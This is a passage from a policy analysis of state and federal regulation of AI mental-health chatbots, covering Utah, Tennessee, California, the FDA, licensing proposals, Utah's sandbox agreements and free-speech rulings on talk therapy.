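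The conditions are in Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the bill as enrolled. The supplier must write a safety policy, file it with the state, pay a fee, and have complied with all of it at the time of the alleged violation. The policy has to state what the chatbot is for and what it cannot do, and it has to describe how the supplier:

- involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot;
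- tests it before release and regularly afterwards;
- lets users report harmful conversations;
- responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm;
- puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit.

The supplier must also keep records of the underlying AI models, the training data, its privacy compliance and its continuing work on safety. A small company that builds on someone else's model may struggle to do this, because it often will not know what data that model was trained on.

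Tests must ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. To show that, a supplier would need to know how often human therapy harms people and measure its own product in the same way, which few companies could do well. But the state does not have to read or approve the policy before the product goes on sale, so the quality of the tests would matter only if the licensing authorities brought a case.

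The incentive to file a policy depends on the threat of an unlicensed-practice case. If a court decided that software cannot practice a profession, companies would have no reason to earn a defense against such a case. The defense doesn't cover breaches of the consumer rules, so a company with an excellent filed policy could still be fined for a missing notice. Under the bill's summary, companies that comply would get "rebuttable presumptions," so the state would have to disprove their good conduct. The enacted text instead puts the burden of proof on the company.

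Utah also has a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes rules for individual companies that accept conditions and reporting requirements. This comes closer to approving the system itself.

### Laws about claims

Tennessee chose a much smaller version of the same approach. SB 1580, which the governor signed on April 1, 2026, takes up less than a page, according to LexBlog (2026). Since July 1, developers and deployers of an AI system may not advertise or represent to the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional." People can sue over violations, which they cannot do under Utah's chapter. The law's definition of AI, as quoted by Healthcare Law Insights (2026), includes systems that perform functions "generally associated with human intelligence," which is broad enough to cover nearly any chatbot.

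Ruder's list of seven states that "ban" AI therapy chatbots wrongly includes Tennessee. SB 1580 restricts what a company claims about its system, so a company that makes no prohibited claim can offer the same conversations as before. The confusion may have begun with the bill's early summary, which the Tennessee Department of Health still prints. It describes a prohibition on "developing or deploying" a system, but only one that makes the prohibited claim. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* correctly classifies the law as a limit on how chatbots represent themselves, alongside one that Idaho enacted in the same week.

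The words "able to act as" extend the law somewhat beyond titles. A company that calls its product "as good as a therapist" has not given it a title, but has arguably claimed that it can do a therapist's job.

### Companion chatbot laws

Other states regulate companion chatbots whether or not they are sold as therapy. *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*, by Ceriotti and Fowler, quotes the companion-chatbot law that New York passed with its 2025 budget. Operators must tell users at the beginning of any interaction that they are not communicating with a human. They must also have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and give users information about crisis services.

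California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, follows the same pattern. It requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and to follow safety rules with users who show distress or suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop. The same week, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a companion-chatbot bill that its supporters wanted for children's safety. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, attributed the veto to "tremendous pressure from the tech lobby." In 2026 the legislature passed SB 1119, which Newsom signed. WilmerHale reports that it requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, sue the operator.

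Nebraska's LB 525, enacted on April 14, 2026, requires any conversational AI service to disclose that it is AI, with a further notice for minors, according to Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026). The law also prohibits these services from representing themselves as designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care.

The suicide protocols do more than the other rules here because they change what the system does at the moment of greatest danger. They also apply to products whose makers never offered treatment. Their weakness is that a protocol that responds to an explicit statement about suicide may miss a user who only hints at it over several weeks.

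### California's SB 903 and its veto

California's SB 903 would have moved the state toward the first position. Early versions resembled the Illinois act and took its name. The California Legislature's *SB 903*, a Senate floor analysis, describes a ban on offering psychotherapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

By the time the bill reached the governor it was narrower. The enrolled text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), barred companies from advertising psychotherapy that they delivered through companion chatbots. In connection with psychotherapy, it also required a licensed professional to review and approve an AI system's work before the system could:

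- make therapeutic decisions;
- hold therapeutic conversations with clients;
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- judge how urgently someone needed therapy, or what kind.

Unlike the Illinois act, the bill would have allowed AI to detect emotions if a clinician checked the result. A system that had FDA clearance and complied with federal health-privacy law could have talked to clients without review. For every other system, the text did not specify whether the professional had to approve a conversation before, during or after it took place, whereas Colorado specified the timing. Staff at the Board of Behavioral Sciences had raised the problem of which board would be in charge, and the enrolled bill resolved it by letting the director of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs decide in doubtful cases.

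The bill's four sponsors were the National Union of Healthcare Workers and the state associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioral health providers. Scott Parker, who heads the psychologists' association, said in the release from Senator Steve Padilla's office that a chatbot cannot provide the "clinical judgment, accountability, and human connection" of psychotherapy. All four groups represent people or organizations that deliver care, so they had a commercial as well as a professional interest in the bill. Almost no legislators opposed it. LegiScan records no Senate votes against it at any stage, one in an Assembly committee and one on the Assembly floor.

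Newsom's veto on September 30, 2026 was therefore the bill's first serious opposition. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), the governor objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. A clinic's software could have given a new patient a standard depression questionnaire and added up the score, but a license holder would have had to approve using that score to move the patient up the waiting list. Each approval would take little time, but the time would add up for a clinic with hundreds of people waiting. The bill's supporters could reply that a wrong score does harm when it determines the order of a waiting list.

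The governor invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements. The governor's reasons for the veto concern how clinics run. They are not a defense of AI therapists, so counting the veto as a victory for the consumer-protection position would be a stretch.

Newsom signed AB 1979 on the same day. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported it, and the Medical Board of California stayed neutral. The chaptered text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), has two parts.

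One part applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. They must take reasonable steps to let license holders exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for license holders, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Licensing boards can seek an injunction when a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. This part doesn't cover software companies that sell directly to the public, and it doesn't clearly cover psychologists who practice alone.

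The other part does apply to software companies, and it protects users' confidentiality without banning the products. It covers "health care chatbots," meaning generative AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, are marketed as supporting health services, and use a person's health information to provide that support. A business that offers one to consumers for managing health information, or for diagnosing, treating or managing a condition, must now follow California's medical-confidentiality law as a health care provider would. A violation that causes economic loss or personal injury is a misdemeanor.

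AB 1979, AB 489 and SB 243 together put California close to the first position for clinics and the second for companies.

### One product in five states

Suppose a company sells adults with depression a monthly subscription to a chatbot that offers exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment in which people learn to notice and test the thoughts that keep their mood low. The chatbot uses generative AI, remembers earlier conversations and works without a human therapist. The FDA has not cleared it. A product sold to treat depression may count as a medical device under federal law, but state rules differ considerably.

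| State | Can the maker sell it as a treatment for depression? | What the maker must do | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No | Have licensed professionals conduct the therapy, recast the product as self-help, or withdraw it | IDFPR |
| Colorado | Probably, if it avoids the forbidden claims | Drop any claim to provide psychotherapy, to match a therapist's services or to offer therapist-client confidentiality | Attorney general |
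| Utah | Yes, at some risk of a licensing case | Disclose that it is AI at the required times, keep users' messages from third parties, limit advertising, and file a safety policy if it wants the defense | Division of Consumer Protection; licensing authorities |
| Tennessee | Yes, under the 2026 law | Never present it as a qualified mental health professional, or as able to act as one | Private plaintiffs |
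| California | Uncertain | Avoid words that imply a licensed human, follow medical-confidentiality law, and probably have a crisis protocol | Licensing boards and law enforcement |

Illinois is the only one of the five where the product itself is the legal problem. Hiring a therapist to supervise the chatbot would not make it legal, because clinicians there may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, so the chatbot would be limited to paperwork. Calling the product self-help might work, but the maker would have to stop offering to treat depression, and the act might still apply because its definition of therapy includes services that "improve" mental health. Moving the company elsewhere would not help, since Ceriotti and Fowler advise that the act applies to anyone serving Illinois residents.

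In Colorado, an app's maker mainly has to change how its website describes the product. "Cognitive behavioral therapy in your pocket" is a claim to provide psychotherapy, or close enough to one that a cautious lawyer would remove it. "Exercises for low mood" is probably safe. But a Colorado therapist who assigned the app as homework might have to take part in real time, even though a customer without a therapist could use it alone.

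If the maker replaced the generative model with fixed exercises, Utah's HB 452 would no longer apply to the product or require any notices. That might make the product safer, since a fixed script cannot make up bad advice, or only less useful.

Tennessee's 2026 law places the fewest requirements on the maker and regulates neither data nor crisis response. California's confidentiality duties should begin on January 1, 2027, the usual date for bills signed in 2026. SB 243's crisis rules apply if the chatbot counts as a companion, and a system that remembers its users and maintains a relationship with them may well count as one. The largest uncertainty is whether the psychology board would apply the state's old practice act to the company. None of the new laws would protect the company from that in the way Utah's defense might. A California clinic that gave the app to its patients would have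 a different problem, because AB 1979 would probably treat the app as performing a licensed function on its own.

### Does disclosure protect anyone?

The main objection to this approach is that honest labels do not make bad treatment safe. A depressed person can know they are talking to a machine and still follow its advice to stop seeing friends. Most of the rules in Utah and Tennessee would not protect that person because they only address deception.

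There seems to be no published study of whether notices like Utah's change what users of mental-health chatbots do. Utah requires the notice again after a user has been away for seven days, New York requires it at the start of each interaction, and Rhode Island adds a reminder every three hours. These differences suggest that legislators are guessing, since states would presumably have copied an interval known to work. A company could test this cheaply by showing different users different notices and comparing how long they stay, what they disclose and whether they go on to see a therapist, but none of these laws requires it to.

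Telling users that a chatbot is an AI can help only those who think it is human, so the value of the disclosure depends on how many do. That number could be large for a character called "Psychologist" that writes like a human professional, but it is surely small for ChatGPT. The more common mistake may be to know that the product is software and still believe it provides proper treatment, a mistake that worried the sponsors of Colorado's act. An AI disclosure doesn't correct that belief. A notice that the product is no substitute for clinical care would address it more directly, and Colorado requires one for wellness tools to qualify for its exemption. Utah leaves the explanation of a chatbot's limits to the voluntary safety policy.

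Supporters have two replies. The first is that consumer protection covers more than labels. A company that promises relief from depression and cannot deliver it is deceiving its customers, and a regulator can pursue that claim like any other false claim about a product. This is right in principle, but the regulator would have to show that the product does not work, which takes trials that the state is unlikely to pay for. The second reply is that duties to test the system and respond to a crisis address the danger more directly. Here the weakness lies more in Utah's drafting than in the approach, because the legislature wrote a demanding set of safety duties and then made them optional.

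The other reply is that the labeled chatbot should be compared with what its users would otherwise have. The objection is strong if they would otherwise see a good therapist. But if they would otherwise use an unlabeled general-purpose chatbot or have nobody, a product with a privacy duty and a crisis protocol may be an improvement even if its treatment is mediocre. It would still have to be better than nothing, and an on-screen notice cannot establish that.

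## The case for approving or licensing the system itself

A state can't learn whether a chatbot is better than no treatment unless someone tests it, and neither bans nor labeling rules require testing. Illinois forbids all AI therapists, including good ones, while Tennessee allows bad ones as long as their makers don't present them as professionals. Supporters of a third approach want an outside body to examine each system before it treats anyone and to monitor it afterwards.

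Requiring approval or a license for the system itself moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare*, Zach Boyd, the office's director, said that any framework it proposed would require people who wanted to use AI in a regulated profession to show the state that the AI was reliable enough. The FDA, a new licensing body, or a state that runs a regulatory sandbox could evaluate the system.

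### Medical devices and wellness products

The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a digital mental-health device as a product "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". The agency infers intent mostly from labels and advertising, though it can consider other evidence. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for major depressive disorder therefore needs FDA authorization, while one that sells the same chatbot as companionship after a stressful day probably doesn't.

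The second company benefits from the exception for general wellness. In 2016 Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA also has a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone. Their makers may mention some chronic conditions, but only to suggest that healthy habits can lower the risk of those conditions or help people live well with them. The policy requires both low risk and modest claims, but any company can meet the claims requirement by editing its website.

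It is harder to show that a chatbot is low risk. At a meeting of FDA advisers in November 2025, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, argued that generative wellness products can stay low risk under the existing guidance. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should also have professional care, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health-research nonprofit, answered that wellness tools and mental-health devices overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman seems to have the better argument, because a chatbot's replies, unlike a recorded meditation, depend on what the user types, and nobody has screened the users.

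### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The committee, whose advice does not bind the FDA, considered a hypothetical chatbot built on a large language model. In the scenario, a doctor diagnoses an adult with major depressive disorder and prescribes the chatbot for use alone at home, because the patient keeps refusing therapy but will try an app.

Members thought such a product could bring earlier treatment to more people, especially in rural areas. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, since drug use or a metabolic illness can look like depression, and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. They also suggested a single-tap button for reaching help and wanted the prescriber to receive information about how the patient used the app.

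The committee's advice on trials was fairly demanding. Many studies of mental-health apps compare users with people on a waiting list, who get no treatment while they wait, but the committee preferred tougher comparisons. It also asked for measures of how well patients function in daily life, a count of the danger signs the system missed, and testing in stages, starting under clinicians' supervision.

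The FDA then asked what would change if the maker loosened the restrictions. Committee members would consider sale without a prescription only for people with mild depression, and with evidence as strong as for supervised use. They were more worried about a version that diagnoses depression by itself, which they thought the AI systems of late 2025 could not do reliably. They saw the highest risk in a version that diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness in people who have never seen a clinician. That version is close to what a person gets by confiding in ChatGPT, except that OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as treatment. The committee's chair had excluded broadly available tools from the discussion at the start.

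For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted continuous clinician oversight and large pediatric trials, and was very uncomfortable with any sale without a prescription. Meanwhile, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025, according to *AI Chatbots and Mental Health*, published in November 2026 by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### What the FDA has authorized

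The FDA has not authorized any generative AI product for a mental-health condition. Adam Moen, who writes for the app maker Veisund, checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices on September 29, 2026, and found none (*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved*, 2026). None seems to have been announced since. The list does include AI for mental-health assessment. In October, Moen counted six aids for diagnosing autism, none of them a chatbot (*can a chatbot diagnose you*, 2026).

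Moen also found no public FDA action on mental-health chatbots after the committee met. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI more broadly, covering its "unique risks" and its promise for patients, according to Reuter's *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (2026). Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal pilot that lets medical AI reach patients first and prove its safety later. If a therapy chatbot reached patients through that pilot, FDA oversight would appeal much less to people who want systems evaluated before release.

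The FDA has cleared mental-health apps that do not generate their own text. In 2024 it cleared Rejoyn for adults who have major depressive disorder and already take an antidepressant. The six-week program combines memory exercises using pictures of faces with short lessons based on cognitive behavioral therapy. In July 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as lost motivation. According to *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026), it is a prescription app for adults, for use alongside a clinician's outpatient care.

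Rejoyn's developers wrote its lessons in advance, so an FDA reviewer can read everything a patient will see. With a generative chatbot, a reviewer can only sample conversations and estimate how often a bad one will occur. A generative chatbot would probably also face a harder legal route. Motivista went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The first generative therapy chatbot would have no close equivalent and would probably need the FDA's De Novo process for novel devices. Zuckerman told the committee that this route should require randomized trials.

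Trials and FDA submissions cost money that a start-up may not have. Woebot, a company whose staff wrote its chatbot's replies in advance, closed its consumer app in June 2025, and its founder, Alison Darcy, mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of FDA authorization. The chief executives of two small companies made similar complaints to the committee. Critics can fairly say that the FDA route puts companies at a disadvantage for being honest about what their products do. A company that claims to treat depression pays for years of research, while a competitor that claims to help with low mood can start selling at once.

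Insurance gives companies some reason to take the harder route of FDA clearance. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health-research agency, told the committee that insurers tend to cover FDA-cleared prescription apps and do not yet cover standalone conversational tools. But clearance would not let a chatbot provide therapy on its own in every state. Illinois makes no exception for cleared chatbots, and Colorado would still require the therapist to take part live.

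### The British approach

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Under its 2025 guidance on digital mental-health technology, it then looks at what the software does. An app that only displays information or stores a diary is unlikely to count as a medical device, while one that uses AI to adapt treatment for a person with depression probably will.

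Medical device status in Britain has not guaranteed outside review. When the guidance came out, much medical software fell into the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance and no outside body checks it. The MHRA planned to move many of these products into higher classes. A chatbot called Limbic Access received a higher-class certificate in 2023, but it collects information from people who refer themselves for talking therapy in the National Health Service (NHS) and doesn't treat them.

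Britain has a second check because the NHS pays for so much care. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, worked with the MHRA on digital mental health. In 2023 it recommended several digital therapies for depression and anxiety, with support from a practitioner, while the NHS gathered more evidence. A British company can still avoid medical claims and sell directly to the public, but it will find it harder to get NHS funding. Users can also report harm from a software device through the Yellow Card scheme, which also collects reports of side effects from medicines. This gives an injured user a more obvious place to complain than an American licensing board.

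### A license for the AI

Some physicians and lawyers think the device framework is the wrong model for AI that can discuss anything. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in JAMA Internal Medicine, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) noted that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. According to *From Software to Practitioner*, Dattani's (2025) summary of the article, general-purpose language models probably meet the legal definition of a device when clinicians use them, but remain largely unregulated. Bressman and colleagues would license clinical AI much as states license clinicians. Their proposal is about medicine in general, but it fits therapy at least as well, since therapists work mostly by talking.

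The article responded partly to the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off. The bill would require both state authorization and FDA clearance, so a license need not replace FDA device review. Bressman and colleagues thought fully independent practice might still be going too far.

Their plan would create "digital boards" to receive complaints about AI systems. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-economics institute, these boards could put a system on probation, order the developer to patch the model or add guardrails, and suspend or revoke its license. They would also keep a public database of disciplined models. A clinician would supervise any system that had a restricted license or did higher-risk work, and both the clinician and the institution would be liable. Developers would become liable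 as the system gained autonomy in lower-risk work. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter later endorsed licensing in JAMA, particularly for systems that set their own goals and act without supervision.

Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, proposed to the FDA's committee that oversight of therapy chatbots be modeled on the credentialing of clinicians. It would include standards for judging the development team, reviews of transcripts or simulated sessions, and continuing measurement of how clients do. Professional organizations might run the licensing.

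Licensing for human therapists assumes that the person who passed the exam is the person who does the work. That assumption fails when a company updates its model every month, so each part of a license would have to change for an AI system.

| Part of a license | What it could mean for an AI therapist | What monthly updates would require |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Sessions with simulated clients, scored by clinicians | A new exam for each version, with cases the developer has not seen |
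| Defined scope | Named conditions, age groups and levels of severity | A check that each version still refuses or refers cases outside its scope |
| Supervised practice | Clinicians review conversations before the system works alone | A rule for which updates send the system back to supervision |
| Renewal | A periodic audit of complaints, test results and client outcomes | Continuous reporting, because a yearly audit would judge versions already retired |
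| Discipline | Ordered patches, probation, suspension or revocation | Tests of the patch itself, since it creates another new version |

The examination is the easiest part to repeat. Leo Celi and a colleague from MIT told the FDA's committee how systems could be tested in a laboratory with simulated personas, including people in crisis, and urged the agency to make companies give independent researchers access for such tests. Once a board had built a large, secret set of cases, it could run them overnight on every new version. A good score would show that the system handles those cases, though real clients may behave differently from simulated ones.

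Supervised practice is much harder to repeat. A would-be psychologist in California needs at least 3,000 hours of it. A chatbot could hold 3,000 hour-long conversations at once, but clinicians would need weeks or months to review them, and by then the company might have replaced the model. A system that had to restart supervision after every update would never finish, but if updates never required a restart, a company could qualify with a cautious model and then swap in a more engaging one.

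The FDA's partial answer is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them, the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and later changes within the plan need no new application. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the team behind the Dartmouth chatbot Therabot, told the committee that developers should test their systems continually while the FDA audits how they do it. A licensing board could work the same way. But many therapy products run on a model that another company owns, and a small developer can't promise how that model will change. A board would probably have to require such developers to keep using a fixed version until the next one passed review.

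A licensing board could protect more people by revoking a chatbot's license than by revoking a therapist's, because revocation could stop every copy of the chatbot in the state at once. It would also cut off every client on the same day, including people in the middle of treatment, so the license should require a plan for transferring them to other care.

There is serious doubt about whether any board could do this work. In an editorial accompanying the JAMA Internal Medicine article, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) questioned whether regulators have the expertise and who would be responsible for the AI's decisions. Psychology boards employ people who can judge a complaint about a colleague, but few of them could design a test for a language model. Similarly, Zuckerman told the committee that an understaffed FDA would struggle to monitor devices that change frequently.

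States could share an examiner, as they already share a national exam for psychologists. It would make little sense for fifty boards to test the same model separately. Thousands of license holders fund a state's psychology board through their fees, so no single one has much influence over its budget. A board that licenses AI systems might instead depend on fees from a few large companies, and could lose a large share of its income if it revoked the largest company's license.

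### Utah's sandbox

Utah already does something close to licensing individual systems, though the state avoids calling it that. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes a state rule for one company and one product. The agency that enforces the rule, usually the Division of Professional Licensing in health care, must also sign. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. The state can end it at any time for any reason, and patients keep all their rights to sue.

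The first agreement, in December 2024, was with ElizaChat, whose app lets schools offer teenagers conversations about relationships, emotions and personal goals (TechBuzz News (2024)). The company's main legal benefit is modest. It has 30 days to fix the problem if the app strays into therapy, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025). In return, ElizaChat has to send severe cases to trusted adults, get parents' consent, roll out the app in phases and report regularly to the state. The state's work with mental-health companies also informed HB 452, Utah's chatbot law.

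ElizaChat provides little evidence about AI therapists because the app is not supposed to provide therapy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes the safeguards but gives no results, two years after the signing. Boyd told Government Technology that the company was sharing data with the state. Other legislatures would benefit if Utah published some of that data, particularly how often the app sent a student to an adult and how often it missed a student who needed help.

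The agreement with Legion Health, a virtual clinic, has more exact conditions, but it covers psychiatric prescriptions, not conversation. Legion's AI may renew some existing prescriptions, such as common antidepressants. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances. It must hand the patient to a human if it detects suicidality or signs of mania, or if the patient asks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review the first 250 renewals before they go to the pharmacy, with more than 98 percent agreement required. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, with more than 99 percent agreement required, before the state moves to monthly random samples. As of December 2, 2026, Legion had raised $17 million and still planned to start the pilot before the end of the year (Constantin (2026),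 in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*).

Those thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. They would catch a system that is often wrong, but probably not one that makes rare, grave errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in every 10,000 renewals, there is about an 88 percent chance that none would appear in the first 1,250. A system handling a million requests would make that mistake about 100 times. The monthly samples help only if they are large, so Utah depends heavily on patients and pharmacists to report what the samples miss.

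Utah has published some results for Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A clinician was still authorizing every request, so the update provides little evidence of how the AI would perform alone. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

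Utah's medical board objected to how the state supervised this pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) addresses the board's concern that the AI would authorize refills independently, and says state officials look forward to involving the board more in vetting. The board now has an AI working group that comments on proposals before approval. The office also uses outside clinicians as reviewers, and third-party technical evaluators will review new proposals. This arrangement is probably the most practical answer so far to the shortage of technical staff, since a board can give clinical advice without employing engineers.

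Extending the sandbox to therapy would require a different measure of success. Agreement with a physician works for refills because most physicians would make the same decision about the same patient. Two good therapists may respond quite differently to a client's account of a quarrel with a sister, without either being wrong. Utah could still measure agreement on narrower judgments, such as whether a message suggests a risk of suicide or whether a client needs a human. To evaluate the rest of the therapy, it would have to follow clients for months and compare them with similar people who did not use the system. That would amount to a clinical trial, which is hard to finish within a 12-month agreement.

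## The case that talk should not need a license

Reserving therapy for licensed people and requiring chatbots to be tested before release both depend on the idea that a state may demand permission before a conversation begins. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, rejects that idea for human counselors. It argues that counselors talk to people about problems in their lives, and that under the First Amendment the government cannot prohibit "unauthorized talking". On this view, a state may still punish counselors who defraud clients and make those who harm clients pay damages, but it may not require people to get its approval before helping strangers by talking.

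The firm's main case concerns Elizabeth Brokamp, a Virginia-licensed counselor who wants to see clients in the District of Columbia by video. The firm says the District requires a license for anyone who talks with another person to promote that person's long-term "spiritual, social, educational, or career" development. Read literally, the rule would cover a priest or a friend giving frank advice. According to Brokamp's complaint, quoted in Reason's *Therapist Elizabeth Brokamp Fights for the Right To See Patients Virtually*, the District rarely enforces the rule against people without training. Someone less qualified than Brokamp could therefore have started work as a life coach.

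The District could answer this by taking action against more life coaches. But a government that lets untrained people have the same conversations will find it hard to persuade a judge that the license is necessary.

The position is weakest on what happens to clients before anyone proves fraud or harm. Someone who spends two years with an incompetent counselor may never realize it, and may be unable to show that a better one would have done more, so lawsuits are poor protection against that kind of loss. The firm's supporters can reply that people already take advice from clergy, books and relatives without state vetting, and that licensing requirements also keep out good helpers.

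These arguments are about people. How far an AI company could borrow them depends first on what courts have decided about human therapists.

### Two early cases

In 2000 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *National Association for the Advancement of Psychoanalysis v. California Board of Psychology*. Psychoanalysts argued that California could not require a psychology license for work that consists of talking. The court accepted that the talk had some constitutional protection but upheld the requirement for two reasons. The first was that the key part of psychoanalysis was treating emotional suffering, not speech. The second, which has lasted better, was that the requirement would be constitutional even if it limited speech, because California did not dictate what analysts said to their patients.

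The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled against the state's psychology board in *Serafine v. Branaman* (2016). Mary Louise Serafine, who had no psychology license, described herself as a psychologist on the website for her Texas Senate campaign, and the board ordered her to stop. The court held that the board could not apply its rule on who may use that title to a candidate who was seeking votes, not clients. It also struck down part of the statute's definition of practicing psychology as overbroad, meaning it covered too much protected speech along with the speech Texas could regulate. The definition was broad enough to cover ordinary advice about marriage, children or drinking.

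*Serafine* shows the risk a legislature takes when it defines therapy as anything that might improve someone's mental health, as Illinois has done. The decision did not establish that therapy needs no license, and Texas remained free to write a narrower definition.

### NIFLA and Chiles

Many lower courts used to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which encourage women not to have abortions, to post state-written notices. The Court did recognize two situations in which the usual strict test may not apply. A state may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. It may also regulate conduct in a way that affects speech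 only incidentally, as when a surgeon must explain the risks before operating.

The case of Ronald Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian, shows how much *NIFLA* changed. Hines gave pet owners advice by email without examining their animals, which Texas law forbade. The Fifth Circuit rejected his free-speech claim in 2015 but ruled for him in 2024, after *NIFLA*. Libertarian Guide excerpts the 2024 decision in *Restriction on Veterinary Advice Given via Telemedicine Violates First Amendment*.

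The U.S. Supreme Court then took up talk therapy itself in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided 8 to 1 on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado, and some of her young clients wanted help to reduce same-sex attraction or to feel at ease with their bodies. A 2019 state law forbade license holders to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, a practice known as conversion therapy, but expressly allowed them to support a minor's identity exploration or gender transition. A complaint to a board could end in a fine, probation or loss of the license. The lower courts had treated the law as a rule about professional conduct and asked only whether it was rational.

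Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that this test was too weak. Chiles only talked, so the law as applied to her regulated speech, and calling that speech a treatment did not turn it into conduct. The incidental-conduct exception did not apply either. It covers speech tied to a separate unlawful act, such as an offer to sell contraband, and rules unrelated to any message, such as a fire ordinance that happens to stop someone from burning a flag.

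Colorado's position was much weaker because its law took sides. A counselor could tell a gay teenager that acceptance was the right goal, but could not offer to help that teenager change. The Court called this viewpoint discrimination, which governments must nearly always avoid. It sent the case back to the lower courts without striking the law down, although Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, took the opinion as a strong sign that the ban would fail. Chiles had not challenged the ban on physical techniques such as electric shocks.

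*Chiles* does not decide whether a state may require the license, and both sides of that argument can quote it. Gorsuch wrote that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a person's qualifications, which is different from dictating a point of view. But he also noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976, too recent to count as a historical tradition.

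Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately about laws that restrict speech by subject without taking a side. She wrote that such a law would raise "a different and more difficult question" and might not warrant the strictest test in doctors' and counselors' offices, because the state may not be trying to suppress any idea. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have given states even more room, so three justices seem open to ordinary regulation of what therapists say, two short of a majority.

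Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the decision might make therapies that consist only of speech "effectively unregulatable", through either licensing standards or malpractice suits. She listed ordinary rules that a therapist might now challenge, including Alaska's power to discipline an incompetent counselor and a Kansas rule against treating patients cruelly. Her best argument is that a standard of care always favors some viewpoints over others. For example, a state that stops dietitians from telling anorexic patients to eat less is enforcing a viewpoint, and few people would want the state to be neutral there.

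The warning about malpractice looks overstated. The majority distinguished malpractice suits because the client must prove that the therapist's breach of duty caused an injury, and it noted that this requirement can leave room for protected speech. The warning about licensing is more serious, because boards can discipline a therapist for poor care without proof that anyone was hurt, and the majority criticized Colorado's law for punishing speech without such proof. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asked whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise suicide. It almost certainly could, since few interests are as compelling as keeping patients alive. But boards also deal with many lesser failures, such as a counselor whose advice is merely useless, and discipline in those cases would be harder to defend under a strict test.

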